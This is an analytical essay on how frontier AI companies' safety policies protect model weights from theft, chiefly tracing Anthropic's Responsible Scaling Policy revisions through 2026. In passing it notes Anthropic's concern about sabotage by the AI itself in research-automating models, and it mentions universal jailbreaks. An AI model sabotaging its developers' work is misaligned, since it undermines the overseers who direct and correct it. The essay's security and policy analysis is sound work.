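| Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Yes | Yes | No | Amazon, xAI |
| Yes | No | Yes | NVIDIA |
| Yes | No | No | Cohere |
| No | No | No | Naver |

Every company with capability thresholds also protected its weights, but Cohere and NVIDIA protected theirs without setting thresholds. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, aims its controls at malware, phishing, insider threats and similar dangers, and its framework mostly covers harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Its reasons for guarding its weights would apply to any software business.

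Other companies drew more on the sources of the 2023 policies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, explicitly based its security measures on RAND's report and promised to introduce them when its models became proficient at specified dangerous tasks. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, set four security levels matched to capability thresholds. Microsoft expects that models posing critical risk will probably need physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold their weights. RAND had recommended such limits.

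OpenAI also made its security requirements more specific. The version of its *Preparedness Framework* that replaced the beta required six groups of security practices for "high" models, including access management, defence in depth and auditing. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions about safeguards. Paul Nakasone, who had warned about the theft of AI models while running the National Security Agency, joined the committee in 2024.

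METR's count records only whether a policy has a provision, and the provisions vary greatly in strength. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI claimed that its existing security could stop a motivated non-state thief. The count also predates February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy.

Governments were responsible for much of the spread. On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework if they hadn't already. Six of the sixteen, including Inflection, don't appear on METR's list. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to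 protecting their models against theft. A company that added a section on weights in 2025 may have been doing what a government asked, so the eleven policies don't show that eleven companies independently decided theft was a serious danger.

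## Did the policies keep the protection against states that the warnings asked for?

The 2019 and 2022 essays were mainly about theft by states, but neither 2023 policy contained a firm promise to keep states out. OpenAI's policy didn't mention states. Anthropic promised only that states couldn't steal an ASL-3 model without "significant expense", and left stronger protection against them to its sketch of ASL-4.

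Anthropic revised the RSP eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, while its models came much closer to the abilities that would have made the sketch binding.

| Version | States at ASL-3 | Insiders at ASL-3 | Full protection against states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Theft must be expensive for them | Several measures, no stated limit | Sketched for ASL-4 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Only untargeted attacks covered | All covered except the most sophisticated working for states | Expected for models that automate AI research |
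| 2.1, March 2025 | No change | No change | Required if models dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Only those without access to systems that handle weights | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Existing protections kept | Existing protections kept | Recommended to the whole industry |

### Targeted attacks go out of scope

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Its ASL-3 standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic now listed these attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The standard covered state programs only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies. It excluded state programs that "specifically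 target us" and dropped the clause about significant expense.

A spy agency that wants Claude's weights will target Anthropic, so the new exclusion applied to the case the essays were about. Anthropic justified it by saying that further tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model wouldn't make such attackers much more dangerous. For bioweapons this is a good argument, since a state that can invent a new way into Anthropic's network can presumably also hire biologists. The dropped clause had also offered less protection than it seemed to, for the same reasons that RAND distrusted cost as a measure of security.

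The essayists had feared that a state would use stolen technology to get ahead in building AGI, and on this point Anthropic kept more of their concern. It expected that a model able to automate AI research would need security against "model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would need only ASL-3 security, while one that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4. This made protection against states a requirement rather than an expectation, but for a kind of model that was further off.

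Anthropic never worked out what the requirement involved. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI by Williams and Freund, notes that the company never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

### The list that Anthropic promised

When the second version of the RSP came out, five months after RAND's final report, a reader in the safety community complained that Anthropic had never published the fuller list of ASL-3 measures it had promised, and that it had replaced specific controls with vaguer requirements.

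The second part of the complaint was largely true. Most of the ASL-3 controls in the 2023 appendix were no longer required. Anthropic now had to model the threats, follow recognized security frameworks, plan audits and document how outside hosts of its models met the standard. It expected 5–10% of its employees to work on this. It had said in May that about 8% already worked in security or related areas, so it could meet this estimate without increasing that share.

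The reader then remembered a web page where Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3, and welcomed it. The plans contain 17 security measures. For example, staff would get only temporary access to model weights, with a stated justification and a colleague's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. But Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding. It said many of the measures were already in place but didn't specify which. Anthropic had told outsiders much of what they wanted to know, but it hadn't quite kept its promise.

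The same reader also came to accept the looser requirements, after another commenter pointed out that the new version was more exact about which attackers Anthropic had to stop. That matters more than the choice of tools. Nobody knew in advance which controls would work best, so a binding list might have forced the company to waste effort. Anthropic had taken most of the earlier list of controls from RAND's draft and ordinary security practice, and could drop it without giving up the rule that security must rise with capability.

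### Employees who can reach the weights

On 14 May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders. In the October version, Anthropic had promised to reduce "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the promise covers "basic insider risk" and excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

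The new footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. An expert hacker in the accounts department who can't get that access therefore doesn't count as sophisticated.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that a catastrophe involving ordinary bioweapons would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to give them one. It thought few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate junior research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

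The argument is weaker for an employee who publishes the weights, because one leak could give everyone a model without safeguards. The change also moved ASL-3 further from RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand insiders. It could also weaken the promise to withstand criminals, who remained in scope. One commenter later observed that taking over an employee's account is a typical way for a criminal gang to break in. If Anthropic doesn't have to withstand a hostile employee with access, it is unclear how well it must withstand a gang using that employee's account.

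### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Late in 2025 a critic in the safety community argued that Anthropic was probably violating the ASL-3 standard. The argument concerned theft by companies rather than by states. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but it ran Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team could reach the machines and falsify the access records. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on how to prevent this, but the critic believed that most data centres didn't yet take the precautions it described.

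The critic objected that a policy is useless if the company doesn't have to do what it promised. The critic didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year.

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. In a later message, he told the critic that the May 2025 change answered the concern.

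Karnofsky also replied that the threat was out of scope. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access, citing the US government's definition. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers would be enough.

The critic had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own people, perhaps 50 to 100 of them with the relevant access, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky doubted that so many people at the partners had authorized access to weights. But the footnote refers to access to the *systems*, a much broader category. Karnofsky conceded that he had understood it differently, and that even after asking around he didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way.

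The critic read the text more accurately, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and dealt with outside hosts under a separate heading. Whether Anthropic fell short is much harder to judge, because it depends on whether a cloud company's staff could get the weights out, and no public evidence settles that. Another commenter noted that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had examined the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

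The dispute makes little difference to protection against states, since ASL-3 already excluded any state that deliberately targeted Anthropic. But it shows that outsiders could verify little even about protection against the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer or to fit the threat better.

### State protection becomes a recommendation

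Anthropic released the next version, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped its commitment to pause when its security fell behind. According to Williams and Freund, security against theft by states now appeared only among the company's recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company pauses to improve its protections while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast development proceeds, and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

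Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that a developer whose model can automate the work of top AI researchers make a strong case that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, could use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan is to run "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. It reported in April that it had launched these projects, but the plan does not commit it to having the protection in place before it builds such a model.

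Even the recommendation is weaker than the 2023 sketch, which was closer to SL5. For models that help novices make known biological weapons, Anthropic now recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". In 2023 it required protection against opportunistic attackers at ASL-2, for models it considered harmless to possess. Anthropic's own ASL-3 measures go further than this recommendation, and it plans to keep them.

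Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic started with strong protections under the old policy and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or far behind.

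Anthropic's four revisions between April and July 2026 mostly concerned risk reports, outside review and the definitions of dangerous capabilities. Its changelog lists no change that restored a commitment to keep states out.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published his own assessment when it came out and considered the RSP's effect on security mixed. He wrote that it had spurred a company-wide effort to reach ASL-3, and that Anthropic had built up its security staff and resources more aggressively as a result. Anthropic had also paid more attention to model weights and put a great deal of work into limiting how much data can leave its systems.

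Those limits weren't among the 17 measures Anthropic described in October 2024, so the company probably chose them as its main defence fairly late. Karnofsky thought they were a pretty good bet, though debatable. He worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from what he called the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attacks.

He also said that staff had disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 should stop even skilled technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met it even without the limits on outbound data. If he is right, the May 2025 footnote set the standard at a level Anthropic could have reached without those limits, which were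 its most distinctive security project.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would require protection against states within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to stop state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He recalled that preparing for ASL-4 had seemed to mean either trying approaches that were unlikely to work or making gradual improvements and hoping that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

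He thought the requirement had also given Anthropic's staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because concluding that it had would have forced the company to pause or slow down. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt this pressure himself.

Karnofsky's evidence that the goal was out of reach comes partly from RAND, which had written that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 security to the industry, and RAND's statement doesn't cover SL4. For that level, readers mostly have to rely on Karnofsky's judgement of what Anthropic could have done in two years. He was in a good position to know, but he was also defending the decision.

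### Was it a broken promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they criticized the company for having let people believe the commitment was binding.

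Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy. The 2023 version supports him, since it let the board amend the policy and had an exception for extreme emergencies. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, which made any promise of protection against states also depend on what competitors did. Anthropic now wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

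The critics have a stronger case on whether the goal was realistic. In both October 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By May 2025 those safeguards included security against theft by states. Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has said that he began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, three months before Anthropic repeated that statement. He didn't specify which arguments he was making at that point.

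Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the 2026 decision. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather it admitted this than had a commitment it wouldn't follow. That view is reasonable, but it also implies that the protection against states had always been weaker than the published text suggested.

### What the retreat can show about 2023

The warnings may have influenced Anthropic's policy even though the company later dropped the strongest protection. A company can adopt a goal because somebody persuaded it, then give the goal up when it turns out to be too expensive.

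Anthropic kept ASL-3, which Ladish estimated its commercial interests would largely justify, but stopped promising the more expensive protection against states. Commercial interests therefore don't explain very well why it wrote the ASL-4 sketch. The safety community's view of AI explains it better, but this is only modest evidence of the community's influence, because the sketch required almost nothing of Anthropic in 2023 and American officials were also warning that China might steal AI models.

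Karnofsky promoted the security of model weights in 2023, then led the revision that stopped promising to protect them against states. This makes it hard to describe the retreat as a company discarding the community's idea. If he remembers his early doubts correctly, at least one of the people behind the original design saw protection against states as an aspiration from the start.

Anthropic gave careless competitors as its reason for the retreat. Readers of Ladish and Heim's essay had raised the same problem in 2022, and one had suggested treaties or deterrence as part of the answer. In its 2026 recommendations, Anthropic suggests that parties bound by a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights.
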